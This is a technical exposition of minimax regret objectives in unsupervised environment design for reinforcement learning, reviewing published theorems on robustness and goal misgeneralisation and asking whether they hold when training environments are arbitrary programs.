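# Minimax regret guarantees when any program can be a training environment

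## Regret, levels and environments written as programs

Minimax regret is a rule for making choices when the probabilities of the possible circumstances are unknown. An option's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best choice for the circumstances that arise, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951. Since 2020, researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, have used the rule to decide which environments an agent should train in. The rule is attractive because it offers a robustness guarantee, a fixed limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best attainable performance in any environment of a given set. The theorems behind this guarantee assume a finite set, such as all the mazes that fit on a small grid.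 Language models can now write environments as computer code, so the set may in principle contain every program a computer could run.

### Policies, levels and regret

At each step, an agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, a number that can be zero or negative. A policy gives the probability of each next action for every history of observations and actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor slightly below 1. "Return" here means the expected return when outcomes are random.

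A level is one fully specified environment, with every wall and starting position fixed. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP, to describe a whole family of levels at once. It consists of sets of actions, observations and states, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state, an observation function, a reward function, a discount factor and a set Θ of free parameters. It is partially observable because the agent sees observations rather than the state itself, and underspecified because the designer has left Θ open. In a maze, Θ might hold the possible positions of the blocks and the goal, and fixing one setting θ gives one level.

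Published definitions differ in how much θ controls. Dennis and colleagues make the transition function depend on θ and allow θ to change at every time step, which suits a simulated robot that has to cope with shifting forces. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) lets θ set the starting state as well, but keeps a single reward function for all levels. When levels are programs, the reward function must also be allowed to vary between levels.

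Write U(π, θ) for the return of policy π on level θ. The regret of π on θ is then

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ).

A policy's regret on a level is never negative, and it is zero when no other policy would do better on that level. The best policy π′ is chosen separately for each level θ, and there may be no single policy that is best on all levels.

### Three ways to choose training levels

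In unsupervised environment design (UED), a generator or curator keeps choosing training levels to suit the current policy. In a simple example with invented figures, a robot has to find a goal on a small grid. Its return is 1 if it arrives quickly, less if it arrives slowly and 0 if it never arrives. The example has only two policies and three levels, to keep the arithmetic short. The first policy heads straight for the goal and gets stuck at obstacles. The second follows the walls, which is slow but works in winding corridors.

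| | Open room | Winding corridor | Goal walled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head straight: return | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the wall: return | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Head straight: regret | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Follow the wall: regret | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Domain randomisation draws levels from a fixed distribution and trains a policy for the best average score across them. Blocks scattered at random seldom form a corridor. Suppose 95% of the levels are open rooms, 1% are corridors and 4% have sealed goals. A policy that heads straight averages 0.95 and one that follows the wall averages about 0.77, so training favours heading straight even though that policy cannot solve a corridor.

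Maximin return picks the policy whose lowest return is as high as possible. Both policies have a lowest return of 0, at the walled-in goal, so the rule ranks them equally. The problem is worse in training, because an adversary rewarded for lowering the return can do no better than seal off the goal. No policy can raise the return there, so the adversary has no incentive to change the maze, and the agent learns nothing. Dennis and colleagues saw this in their mazes and with a simulated one-legged hopper. They capped the adversary's strength at first and raised the cap over 300 iterations. Once the adversary had its full strength, the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

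Minimax regret (MMR) picks the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. Every policy has regret 0 when the goal is walled in, because the best possible return there is also 0, so an adversary that scores environments by regret gains nothing from building one like this. Heading straight does have regret in the corridor, where it does badly and another policy does well. The largest regret is 0.2 for following the wall and 0.6 for heading straight, so MMR picks the wall-follower of the two.

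These rules were used in decision theory long before machine learning. Dennis and colleagues match domain randomisation to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, maximin to Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Savage. They also give a payoff table on which averaging fails under any fixed distribution. One policy scores 75 on each of five levels. Each of five other policies scores 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. However the levels are weighted, the average score across these five policies is 80, so at least one of them beats the steady policy's 75. Yet each of the five has a worst-case regret of 100, compared with 25 for the steady policy. Whether 75 everywhere is the better choice depends on how bad a zero is, which the table doesn't show.

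Small experiments in the same paper support this. Agents trained on generated grids with at most 50 blocks, then were tested on human-designed mazes. Agents trained on estimated regret solved one labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the maximin version and 0% for domain randomisation. On a harder maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each.

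### The game between agent and adversary

Choosing levels by regret sets up a two-player game. The agent picks a policy, the adversary picks a level, and the agent loses exactly what the adversary gains, which is the regret. Either side may also play a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over its options. For the adversary, this is a distribution over levels.

In the robot example, the agent can lower its worst-case expected regret by choosing a policy at random before each episode, heading straight with probability 1/4 and following the wall with probability 3/4. Its expected regret is then 3/4 × 0.2 = 0.15 in the open room and 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.15 in the corridor, compared with a worst case of 0.2 if it always follows the wall. The adversary chooses the open room with probability 3/4 and the corridor with probability 1/4, and never chooses the walled-in goal. Against that mixture,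 both policies have an expected regret of 0.15. Neither side can therefore gain by changing its strategy alone, which makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. The agent's strategy is a minimax regret policy, and 0.15 is the value of the game.

The order of moves matters if mixing is ruled out. If the agent commits to one policy and the adversary then picks the worst level, the regret is 0.2. If the adversary commits to one level first, the agent can pick the best policy for it and has regret 0. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of difference, between the min-max and the max-min value, the minimax gap, although its definition allows the adversary to mix over levels. Mixing closes the gap in the example, and a finite game always has an equilibrium once both sides may mix. With infinitely many levels,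 neither a closed gap nor an equilibrium is guaranteed without further assumptions.

### How training methods look for high-regret levels

Computing exact regret requires the best possible return on each level, which is rarely known. Practical methods estimate regret instead, and they differ mainly in where they get candidate levels.

Dennis and colleagues proposed PAIRED, which trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels as the main agent. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the main agent's average return. The generator and the antagonist both learn to increase this difference. If a level's goal is sealed off, neither agent scores, so the difference is zero and the generator is not rewarded for building the level. But the estimate depends on the antagonist's skill, so it cannot distinguish a solvable level that the antagonist has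 not yet solved from an unsolvable one.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robust prioritised level replay (PLR⊥), which generates levels at random instead of training a generator and keeps a buffer of those with the highest estimated regret. The agent runs on each new level only so that the method can score it, and learns only on levels replayed from the buffer. The agent therefore trains on less data, but this avoids updates on random levels, which would pull the policy towards whatever suits random levels. A common score is the positive value loss, which measures roughly how much better an episode turned out than the agent predicted.

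*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which builds on levels that have already proved useful. ACCEL takes a level from the buffer, makes a few small changes such as adding or removing a block, and keeps the result if its estimated regret is high. This relies on similar levels having similar regret, which is often a reasonable assumption for mazes but a doubtful one for code, where flipping one comparison sign can turn a solvable task into an impossible one.

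*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that current regret approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem worsens as environments get larger.

### Regret that no policy can remove

In the sealed maze, regret is zero because no agent can succeed. In the opposite case, success is possible on every level but regret stays high. Beukman and colleagues give an example with two T-mazes, in which the agent walks up a corridor to a junction and turns left or right. One arm gives a reward of +1 and the other −1. The good arm is on the left in the first maze and on the right in the second, but the agent's observations up to the turn are the same in both.

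If the agent turns left with probability q, its expected return is 2q − 1 in the first maze and 1 − 2q in the second. The best return in each maze is +1, achieved by always turning left in the first and always turning right in the second. The regrets are 2 − 2q and 2q. They add up to 2 for any q, so the larger is at least 1. A coin flip (q = 1/2) achieves this minimum, with an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1 in both mazes.

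If the two mazes are equally likely, every policy that cannot tell them apart has an average regret of 1. This is the irreducible regret, defined as the smallest expected regret that any available policy attains on a distribution of levels. It depends on which policies are available. If the policy could see θ, it could turn the correct way in each maze, and the irreducible regret would be zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their main results that the policy sees the level, and they treat the other case in an appendix. For a level written as a program, seeing the level would amount to reading the source code.

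### When the level is a program

In the older maze work, a level is a few dozen numbers that configure a prewritten simulator. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) describes the usual level as a random seed that yields one static layout under fixed rules. A program-defined environment replaces the seed with executable code, which can change the rules.

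Four functions are enough to define an environment. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes tasks for a simulated robot by supplying the reset, step, reward and termination code. In a task of crossing a bridge with moving segments, for example, the reset function puts the robot at the near end and the segments in their places. The step function advances the simulation by one tick, given the robot's action. The reward function scores progress, and the termination function ends the episode if the robot falls. The dynamics, reward and episode length are therefore all free parameters.

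The UPOMDP can represent levels written as programs with little change. Θ is a set of program texts, the state is the running program's memory, and the transition function is the interpreter that executes the step code. All the programs must share one format for actions and observations so that a single policy can run on them. The reward function must also depend on θ, as in the version Mitsides and colleagues use.

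Multiplying every reward in a program by a thousand also multiplies its regret by a thousand, so an adversary that maximises regret will choose that program. With one fixed reward function, the simulator determines any limit on the return, but when programs define the rewards, someone has to impose a limit or worst-case regret has no finite bound. One way is to rescale every return to lie between 0 and 1.

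Writing environments as programs also changes what the worst case is taken over. Mitsides and colleagues work in Craftax, a game of exploration and combat, where a generated level can alter how damage works or what unlocks the next dungeon floor. A single such level also draws a new map every episode, so its regret is an average over maps and can be small even if the agent does terribly on some of them. A small worst-case regret over these programs therefore does not imply a small regret on every map they produce.

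### Three meanings of "the space of programs"

A guarantee "over all programs" can refer to three quite different things: a finite set, an infinite set or a probability distribution.

**Programs up to a fixed length and running time.** A limit on length makes the set of programs finite, though there are more than 10^240 texts of at most 100 bytes. A limit on running time ensures that each episode ends and that each program touches a limited amount of memory, so the set of states is finite too. Programs that overrun need a convention, such as ending the episode with no further reward. Theorems for finite sets can then apply in principle, but the set is too large to search exhaustively, and random sampling of the kind PLR⊥ relies on would return mostly text that does not run.

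The set of all programs is countably infinite, because one can list programs by length and then alphabetically, but the list never ends. There is no uniform distribution over this set, since equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity and zero probabilities to zero. Domain randomisation therefore has to favour some programs over others. There may also be no largest regret, if the regrets climb towards a limit without reaching it. Some programs never finish computing a single step, and no general procedure can identify all of these in advance. Faldor and colleagues argue that their approach could potentially create any computable environment, because Python can express any computation. Their system writes code for one physics simulator, PyBullet, which covers a far smaller set of environments.

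**The programs that a given language model tends to write** form a probability distribution, and a set only in a loose sense. Mitsides and colleagues write this distribution as P_FM(·|c), the probability that the foundation model FM produces a given program when its prompt is c. The prompt includes an earlier level and the agent's current success rates, so the distribution shifts as the agent learns. A short trial run then filters out code that crashes. Unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely continuations, a language model gives some positive probability to every text up to its length limit, so it could write nearly any program within that limit. The programs it actually writes in a training run are a tiny and rather conventional selection. A program with a probability of one in a billion under the model barely changes an average over the distribution, but it counts in full towards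 a worst case over everything the model could write. A training run that samples a few thousand levels will almost certainly never include it.

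## What the finite theorems promise and what they assume

A worst-case guarantee has to cover every level in the set, including levels that training never visits. The case for it rests on a few short proofs, two published by Dennis and colleagues in 2020 and several more by Abdel Sadek and colleagues in 2025. Readers can check the proofs line by line and see which steps would still hold if the levels were programs.

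### Succeeding wherever success is possible

Some tasks have a clear line between success and failure. Suppose every success earns a return between S_min and S_max, and every failure earns a return between F_min and F_max. The distance between the two ranges is

D = S_min − F_max,

and D is larger than the width of either range. Suppose also that a single policy, π*, succeeds on every level where any policy can succeed. Theorem 1 of Dennis and colleagues, the success theorem for short, concludes that every MMR policy succeeds on all of those levels too.

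The proof shows that π* has a smaller worst-case regret than any policy that fails on a solvable level. On a solvable level, π* earns at least S_min and no policy earns more than S_max, so the regret of π* is at most S_max − S_min. On an unsolvable level, all returns lie in the failure range, so the regret of π* is at most F_max − F_min. Both bounds are smaller than D. An MMR policy's largest regret cannot exceed that of π*, so it is also smaller than D. But a policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least S_min − F_max = D there, so it cannot be an MMR policy. (The last line of the published proof assigns this regret to π*, which must be a slip.) The argument also covers policies that only approximately minimize worst-case regret. If W is the width of the wider range, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum still succeeds on every solvable level, provided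 W + ε is less than D.

Maximin return has no such property. In a small counterexample from the same paper, there are two levels, only one of which is solvable. A cautious policy earns 0 on both, while a bolder one earns 100 on the solvable level and −1 on the other. Maximin selects the cautious policy because its worst return is 0 rather than −1, even though that policy fails the solvable level. MMR selects the bolder policy because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the cautious policy.

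The success theorem does not fully carry over to agents that randomise. In the earlier payoff table, a steady policy scores 75 on every level, and five others each score 0 on a different level and 100 elsewhere. If success means a score of at least 75, the steady policy always succeeds, and its largest regret of 25 is the smallest among the six. But an agent that picks one of the other five at random before each episode has an expected return of 80 and a regret of 20 on every level. MMR therefore ranks this mixture above the steady policy, even though the mixture fails in one episode out of five. The last step of the proof does not hold here, because a policy that fails only some of the time can have an expected regret below D.

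The damage is limited when the levels are deterministic. A policy that fails with probability p on a solvable level has regret of at least pD there, so an MMR policy can fail with probability at most W/D. If the reward is always 1 for success and 0 for failure, W is zero and the theorem also holds for randomising agents. Pass-or-fail rewards are therefore safer here than rewards with a bonus for speed.

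The more demanding assumption is that π* exists. No policy succeeds in both of the T-mazes that look identical up to the turn, so π* does not exist for that pair and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### What an equilibrium of training delivers

Theorem 2 of Dennis and colleagues, the equilibrium theorem, gives two conditions under which PAIRED's main agent, the protagonist, has an MMR policy. The generator, protagonist and antagonist must be in a Nash equilibrium, and the generator and antagonist together must be making the best joint response to the protagonist.

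To see why, treat the generator and antagonist as one opponent whose payoff is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. On any level, this difference is largest when the antagonist plays the best policy for that level, and it then equals the protagonist's regret. Let v be the difference at equilibrium. The opponent cannot get more than v against this protagonist, so the protagonist's worst-case regret is v. Any other protagonist policy would give the same opponent at least v, because otherwise the protagonist would have switched to it. No policy therefore has a lower worst-case regret than the protagonist's.

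The published proof uses the minimax theorem, but these two best-response conditions are enough. The argument would also work for infinitely many levels, as long as an equilibrium exists.

The condition on joint responses rules out some equilibria in which the protagonist is useless. Suppose both agents stand still and the generator builds only mazes with a sealed goal. Neither agent can gain by moving, because the goal is out of reach. The generator cannot gain by opening the maze, because both agents would still score 0. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Only a joint change, in which the generator opens the maze and the antagonist walks to the goal, would expose the protagonist's regret. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is poor.

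They also tried two variants of PAIRED that break this partnership. One scores each level by the best result in a population of agents minus the population's average. The other trains two agents and treats whichever is currently better as the antagonist. Agents trained with either variant still solved some difficult test mazes, but they transferred less well than those trained with the original method, and neither variant produced more complex training mazes.

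The labyrinth results from 2020 are mainly of historical interest, as early evidence that a generator rewarded for regret builds useful training levels. Maximin training and domain randomisation also did well on simple test levels, such as an empty room. These results do not test the equilibrium theorem, because nobody showed that training had reached an equilibrium, and PAIRED's agents failed most of their attempts at a solvable labyrinth.

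### Goal misgeneralisation

The later theorems address goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them as if it were pursuing a proxy goal instead of the intended one. Suppose a mouse in a maze is rewarded for reaching cheese, and in training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to run to that corner looks well trained, but when the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still navigates skilfully to the corner.

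Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by whether they can distinguish the proxy goal from the intended goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. For instance, when the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the intended goal. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can take the shortest path to the corner and stay there until time runs out.

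If walls cut off the corner, every policy is equally good at the proxy goal, including policies that avoid the cheese. The level still counts as distinguishing because of the word "some" in the definition. A level where walls cut off the cheese is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy earns 0 under the intended goal.

The risk comes from C-distinguishing levels being more common in deployment than in training. They make up a fraction α of training levels and a fraction β of deployment levels. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

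### Why training on the average permits it

Real training rarely finds an exact optimum, so the theorems allow for a shortfall of ε. Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the expected-value theorem, assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, then some policy is within ε of the best average return in training, is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best intended return there.

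The proof constructs a policy that, on each distinguishing level, plays a proxy-optimal policy that does badly under the intended goal. On every other level, it plays any proxy-optimal policy, which by definition is also optimal for the intended goal. It loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the rest, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C on a fraction β of levels. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, a policy that loses at most 0.01 on average in training can lose more than 0.5 on every level in deployment.

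This theorem concerns what the training objective permits. Whether a learning algorithm arrives at such a policy depends on which policies are easiest for it to learn. More distinguishing levels would help regardless of the algorithm, because a policy that loses more than C on all of them falls more than αC short in training, so the ε threshold excludes it once α reaches ε/C. But to add such levels deliberately, a designer would have to know which levels are distinguishing.

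### Why approximate minimax regret rules it out

Call a policy ε-MMR if its worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable. By Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the robustness theorem, every ε-MMR policy is within ε of the best possible expected return on any deployment distribution over Θ. The argument fits on one line:

regret in deployment ≤ worst-case regret ≤ smallest achievable worst-case regret + ε = ε.

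The left-hand inequality holds because every deployment level belongs to Θ, and an average over levels cannot exceed the maximum. The next inequality is the definition of ε-MMR. The final equality holds because the policy sees which level it is on, so a single policy can follow the best policy for each level. That policy has regret 0 on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. It also attains the best possible expected return on any distribution over levels, so expected regret and lost return are the same quantity.

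The published proof has a small gap here. It shows that for each distribution of levels, some policy has zero regret, but not that one policy works for all of them. The combined policy that the paper constructs in an appendix fills this gap, and the theorem then needs neither an equilibrium nor an exchange of min and max.

Corollary 3 in the paper adds the converse, so a policy is within ε of the best return on every possible distribution of levels if and only if it is ε-MMR. The converse holds because a policy within ε of the best return on every distribution has a regret of at most ε on each one, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret cannot be negative. Any method that produces a policy robust to all shifts within Θ therefore produces an ε-MMR policy.

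The proof is short because a policy that sees the level is ε-MMR exactly when it is within ε of optimal on every level. The hard part is finding such a policy and checking that it meets this condition. If the levels are programs, the combined policy would have to read any program's source code and play that program optimally.

The contrast between the two objectives would disappear if optimisation were perfect. If every level has positive probability, a policy that sees the level and exactly maximises the average return must be optimal on every level. The theorems give different guarantees because a policy within ε of the best average return can still have a large loss on rare levels, while a bound on maximum regret applies to every level.

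### When the adversary is imperfect

The robustness theorem compares policies against an exact worst case, which no training method can compute at scale. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give two more realistic definitions. One is an approximate equilibrium in which the agent is within ε of its best response and the adversary is within δ of its own. In the other, the adversary moves after the agent and comes within η of the highest possible regret for every agent policy. The bound on the shortfall in deployment grows to ε + δ under the equilibrium definition and to ε + η under the other.

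Proposition 3 shows that the three definitions are equivalent in a finite, fully observable setting, apart from these changes in tolerance. Going from an ε-MMR policy to an approximate equilibrium requires the min-max and max-min values to be equal, which a finite set ensures. If they differ, the tolerances in that direction grow by the size of the gap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues remark that Proposition 3 is their only result that relies on finiteness, as long as the relevant maxima and minima exist.

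The opposite direction supplies the guarantee, and it holds for any number of levels. If training finds an approximate equilibrium, the agent's policy is (ε + δ)-MMR. When the set of levels is infinite, however, there may be no equilibrium to find.

In practice, η is the main concern. Suppose an agent has a regret of 0.9 on some rare level, but the adversary's search finds no regret above 0.05. The adversary has missed that policy's worst case by at least 0.85, so η is at least 0.85. When returns lie between 0 and 1, a guarantee with this much slack is nearly useless. Low regret on every level the search found does not bound η.

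### When the agent cannot see the level

Theorem 3 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers agents that see only observations. The agent's policy must come from a set Φ, such as the policies that act identically when two levels look identical. Regret on a level now means the shortfall from the best policy in Φ for that level.

Expected regret on a distribution of levels then splits into two parts:

expected regret = shortfall from the best available expected return + irreducible regret.

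Irreducible regret depends on the distribution, so the theorem needs a term for the difference between the worst case and deployment. This term, the irreducible regret gap g, is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the irreducible regret of the deployment distribution. Every ε-MMR policy is within ε + g of the best available return in deployment.

The proof follows the same steps as the earlier one. Regret in deployment is at most the smallest achievable worst-case regret plus ε. Subtracting the irreducible regret of the deployment distribution gives the shortfall in return, which is at most g + ε.

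The T-mazes show both extremes. The MMR policy there is a coin flip, which earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1 in each maze. If the two mazes are equally common in deployment, the irreducible regret is also 1, so g = 0 and the coin flip is the best an agent can do, as the theorem guarantees. If every deployment maze has its reward on the left, the irreducible regret is 0 and g = 1. Always turning left would earn 1, so the coin flip falls short by 1, the most the theorem allows.

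Suppose we add to the set an ordinary maze that the agent can recognise at once and solve for a return of 1. The T-mazes force a worst-case regret of at least 1 on every policy. A policy that flips a coin in the T-mazes and stands still in the ordinary maze has a regret of 1 on all three levels, so it is an MMR policy. If deployment consists entirely of ordinary mazes, g is 1 and the theorem permits total failure on a task the agent could have solved.

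One pair of levels that the agent cannot tell apart can therefore weaken the guarantee on every other level in Θ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of standard MMR and point to the level-by-level refinement of Beukman and colleagues as a possible remedy.

### Tests in three grid-worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on 13 × 13 mazes in which the agent could see the whole layout. They mixed common, mostly non-distinguishing levels with a fraction α of rarer, mostly distinguishing ones. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels.

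| | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a dish | Keys and chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Reach the cheese | Reach the cheese | Open chests |
| Proxy goal | Reach the top-left corner | Reach the dish | Collect keys as well as chests |
| Common level | Cheese in the corner | Cheese and dish together | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Rare level | Cheese anywhere | Cheese and dish placed separately | 10 keys, 3 chests |
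| α at which domain randomisation succeeds | About 10% | About 1% | About 10% |

Below these thresholds, agents trained by domain randomisation did poorly on distinguishing levels. They still scored well on the common levels, and they scored well on the distinguishing levels when measured by the proxy goal. These results suggest that the agents had the wrong goal and did not simply lack skill.

The regret-based methods were PLR⊥, which replays high-regret levels from a buffer, and ACCEL, which also edits them. Each was tested with two ways of computing regret. The realistic version used the agent's highest return so far on a level in place of the best possible return. The idealised version, the oracle, calculated the best possible return exactly with a graph algorithm. In the corner task, all four combinations avoided goal misgeneralisation at α = 1%, and some did so at lower values. ACCEL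 with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000. PLR⊥ with the realistic estimate was the least robust of the four.

In Keys and chests, ACCEL with the realistic estimate did worse than plain domain randomisation. The rare levels have only three chests, so an agent seldom achieves a high return by luck, and the best return on record stays well below the highest possible return. The estimate therefore understates regret on the levels that matter. ACCEL made this worse by filling the buffer with copies of the wrong levels. In terms of the imperfect-adversary guarantee, η was large even though rare levels were available.

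The adversary's ability to reach distinguishing levels mattered just as much. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse but not the cheese, so they could make near-copies of a distinguishing level but never turn a common level into one. At α = 0, the adversary therefore had no distinguishing levels to copy. A version whose edits could also move the cheese found distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralisation even at α = 0. When each edited level reverted to a common one with probability 1 − α, performance fell below that of the main version. The usefulness of a language model that edits programs would likewise depend on how readily its edits produce cases that separate the two goals.

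Replacing regret with low return, as maximin requires, filled about 80% of the corner-task buffer with unsolvable mazes in most runs, compared with about 18% among randomly generated common levels. The agents failed even on common levels. Longer training helped domain randomisation a little. In the dish task, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising at α = 0.1% after 200 million steps, as one would expect if more training reduces ε. At lower α, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Regret-based runs took about twice as long on the same hardware because they also score levels, but this is far less than the extra time given to domain randomisation.

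The dish task was also designed to encourage misgeneralisation, with observations that encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. With a single copy of each, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even at small α. This fits the expected-value theorem, under which misgeneralisation can occur but need not.

The experiments mostly report average return on random distinguishing levels, whereas the theorem concerns the worst level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also took one wall layout and tested agents with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with more advanced methods did well in more positions, but some still did badly in particular ones. Such an agent may have an excellent average return and still be far from ε-MMR.

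### What each proof step needs

Most of the assumptions are used at an identifiable line in a proof. The assumption that the reward is correct is an exception, because the algebra works for any reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but concede that it may be wrong in such unusual cases. Their framework also has a single reward function for all levels. Programs with their own reward code can fit into it if that function reads the program as part of the state. The intended goal then becomes whatever each program rewards, including anything it rewards because of a bug, and the robustness theorem guarantees that the agent will pursue that goal.

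| Assumption | Where the proofs use it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment levels belong to Θ | Robustness theorem: regret in deployment cannot exceed the worst case | There is no guarantee on levels outside Θ |
| Finite levels, states and actions | Proposition 3: an equilibrium exists | There may be no equilibrium to find, and the minimax gap enters the tolerances |
| Bounded returns | Expected-value theorem: rare levels cost at most α. Success theorem: both ranges have a limited width | A rare level can dominate the average, and the irreducible regret gap can be infinite |
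| Attained maxima and minima | Definition of regret, and the combined policy that is best on every level | Near-best policies can stand in for best ones, and an exact MMR policy may not exist |
| The policy observes the level | Robustness theorem: the smallest worst-case regret is 0, and regret equals lost return | The shortfall grows by the irreducible regret gap |
| Correct reward on rare levels | No line of algebra; it ties the computed return to the intended goal | The agent may competently pursue the wrong goal |
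| The adversary can reach high-regret levels | Definition of ε-MMR: the maximum over all levels | The shortfall grows by η |
| One policy succeeds wherever success is possible | Success theorem: the worst-case regret of π* is below D | The success theorem promises nothing |
| Generator and antagonist respond jointly | Equilibrium theorem: their best payoff equals the protagonist's worst-case regret | The protagonist need only match the antagonist |

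## Whether the regret game has a solution over infinitely many programs

An infinite set of programs can spoil the regret game in four different ways. The min-max and max-min values may differ, in which case the game has no value. The agent may have policies that come ever closer to the min-max value but none that attains it. The adversary may likewise have no best distribution over programs. And even if all of these exist, there may be no algorithm that finds them. (Over an infinite set, "min" and "max" here stand for the limit that the values approach, whether or not any option reaches it.)

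### A game without a value

Suppose the agent's only action in an episode is to name a positive integer m. Program n gives a reward of 1 if m ≥ n and 0 otherwise, and the agent observes nothing that reveals n. The best return on every program n is 1, which the agent gets by naming n. Its regret on program n is therefore the probability that it names a number below n.

However the agent spreads its probability over the integers, nearly all of it lies below some large number. If the agent names a number below one million with probability 0.99, its regret on program one million is 0.99, and its regret approaches 1 on later programs. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of 1, so the min-max value is 1. If the adversary instead commits first to any distribution over programs, the agent can name a number so large that the program almost never exceeds it, so the max-min value is 0. The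 minimax gap is 1, the largest possible when returns lie between 0 and 1.

Game theorists call this the larger number game, and Holzman (2023) gives the same proof in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*. Every policy an agent could learn has the same worst-case regret, so MMR doesn't favor any of them. Even a policy that always names 1 counts as an MMR policy, although it solves only one program.

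A minimax gap also weakens the guarantee for agents that cannot see the level. That guarantee has a slack of g, the min-max value minus the irreducible regret of the deployment distribution. The max-min value is the largest irreducible regret of any distribution, which *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) calls the worst-case minimum Bayesian regret. Therefore, g is at least the minimax gap. In the integer game, g is 1 for every deployment distribution, so the theorem permits total failure even if deployment consists of program 1 alone.

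Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out in an appendix how a gap of size Δ affects approximate equilibria. If the agent is within ε of its best response and the adversary is within δ of its own, then ε + δ is at least Δ. In the integer game, the two shortfalls therefore add up to at least 1, however long training lasts. Every ε-MMR policy is part of an approximate equilibrium with both tolerances set to ε + Δ. Conversely, the agent's policy in an approximate equilibrium with tolerances ε and δ is within ε + δ − Δ of the min-max value, a tighter bound than ε + δ. A small ε + δ would also prove that the gap is small, but measuring δ requires searching the whole set for the worst program.

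All this concerns agents that cannot see which program they are in. If the agent could read n, it would name n and have no regret. More generally, if the agent can see the program and every program has a best policy, the combined policy from the robustness theorem has regret 0 on every program, so it forms an equilibrium with any distribution the adversary chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a finite environment to guarantee an equilibrium in the fully observable case, but that assumption is unnecessary here.

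### When a value exists for any set of programs

Suppose the agent has finitely many actions and observations, and returns on all programs lie within a common bound. Suppose also that on each program the return is continuous in the policy, which means that two policies that agree for long enough earn nearly the same return. Discounting ensures this. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum return is 100, and two policies that agree for the first 1,000 steps differ in return by at most 0.0043. Under these conditions, a combination of old theorems shows that the game has a value for any set of programs and that the agent has an optimal policy.

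A deterministic policy is a table that assigns one action to every possible history. Because there are countably many histories and finitely many actions, any infinite sequence of tables has a subsequence that converges, entry by entry, to some table, so the set of tables is compact. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over tables. The set of these distributions is also compact, and it is convex because a weighted average of two distributions is again a distribution. Holzman's proof for win-lose games uses the same two steps.

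The expected regret of a mixed strategy is the average of the regrets of its tables, so regret is linear in the agent's strategy. It is also linear in the adversary's distribution, but it need not be linear in the agent's action probabilities at each step. Suppose a lock opens for left-left or right-right. An agent that flips a coin once and then repeats its choice always opens the lock, while an agent that flips a coin at each step opens it half the time. The optimal strategy can still run as a single policy, because every mixture of deterministic policies has an equivalent stochastic policy that remembers the history (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023, *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*).

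A corollary in Sion's *On General Minimax Theorems* (1958) then applies, as does a theorem by Hellmuth Kneser and Ky Fan that the paper also states.

| | Sion's corollary | Kneser–Fan | Why the regret game qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's strategies | Convex and compact | Compact | They are distributions over a compact set of tables |
| Adversary's strategies | Convex | Any set | They are distributions over programs |
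| Regret as the agent's strategy varies | Quasi-convex, lower semicontinuous | Convexlike, lower semicontinuous | It is linear, and continuous on each program |
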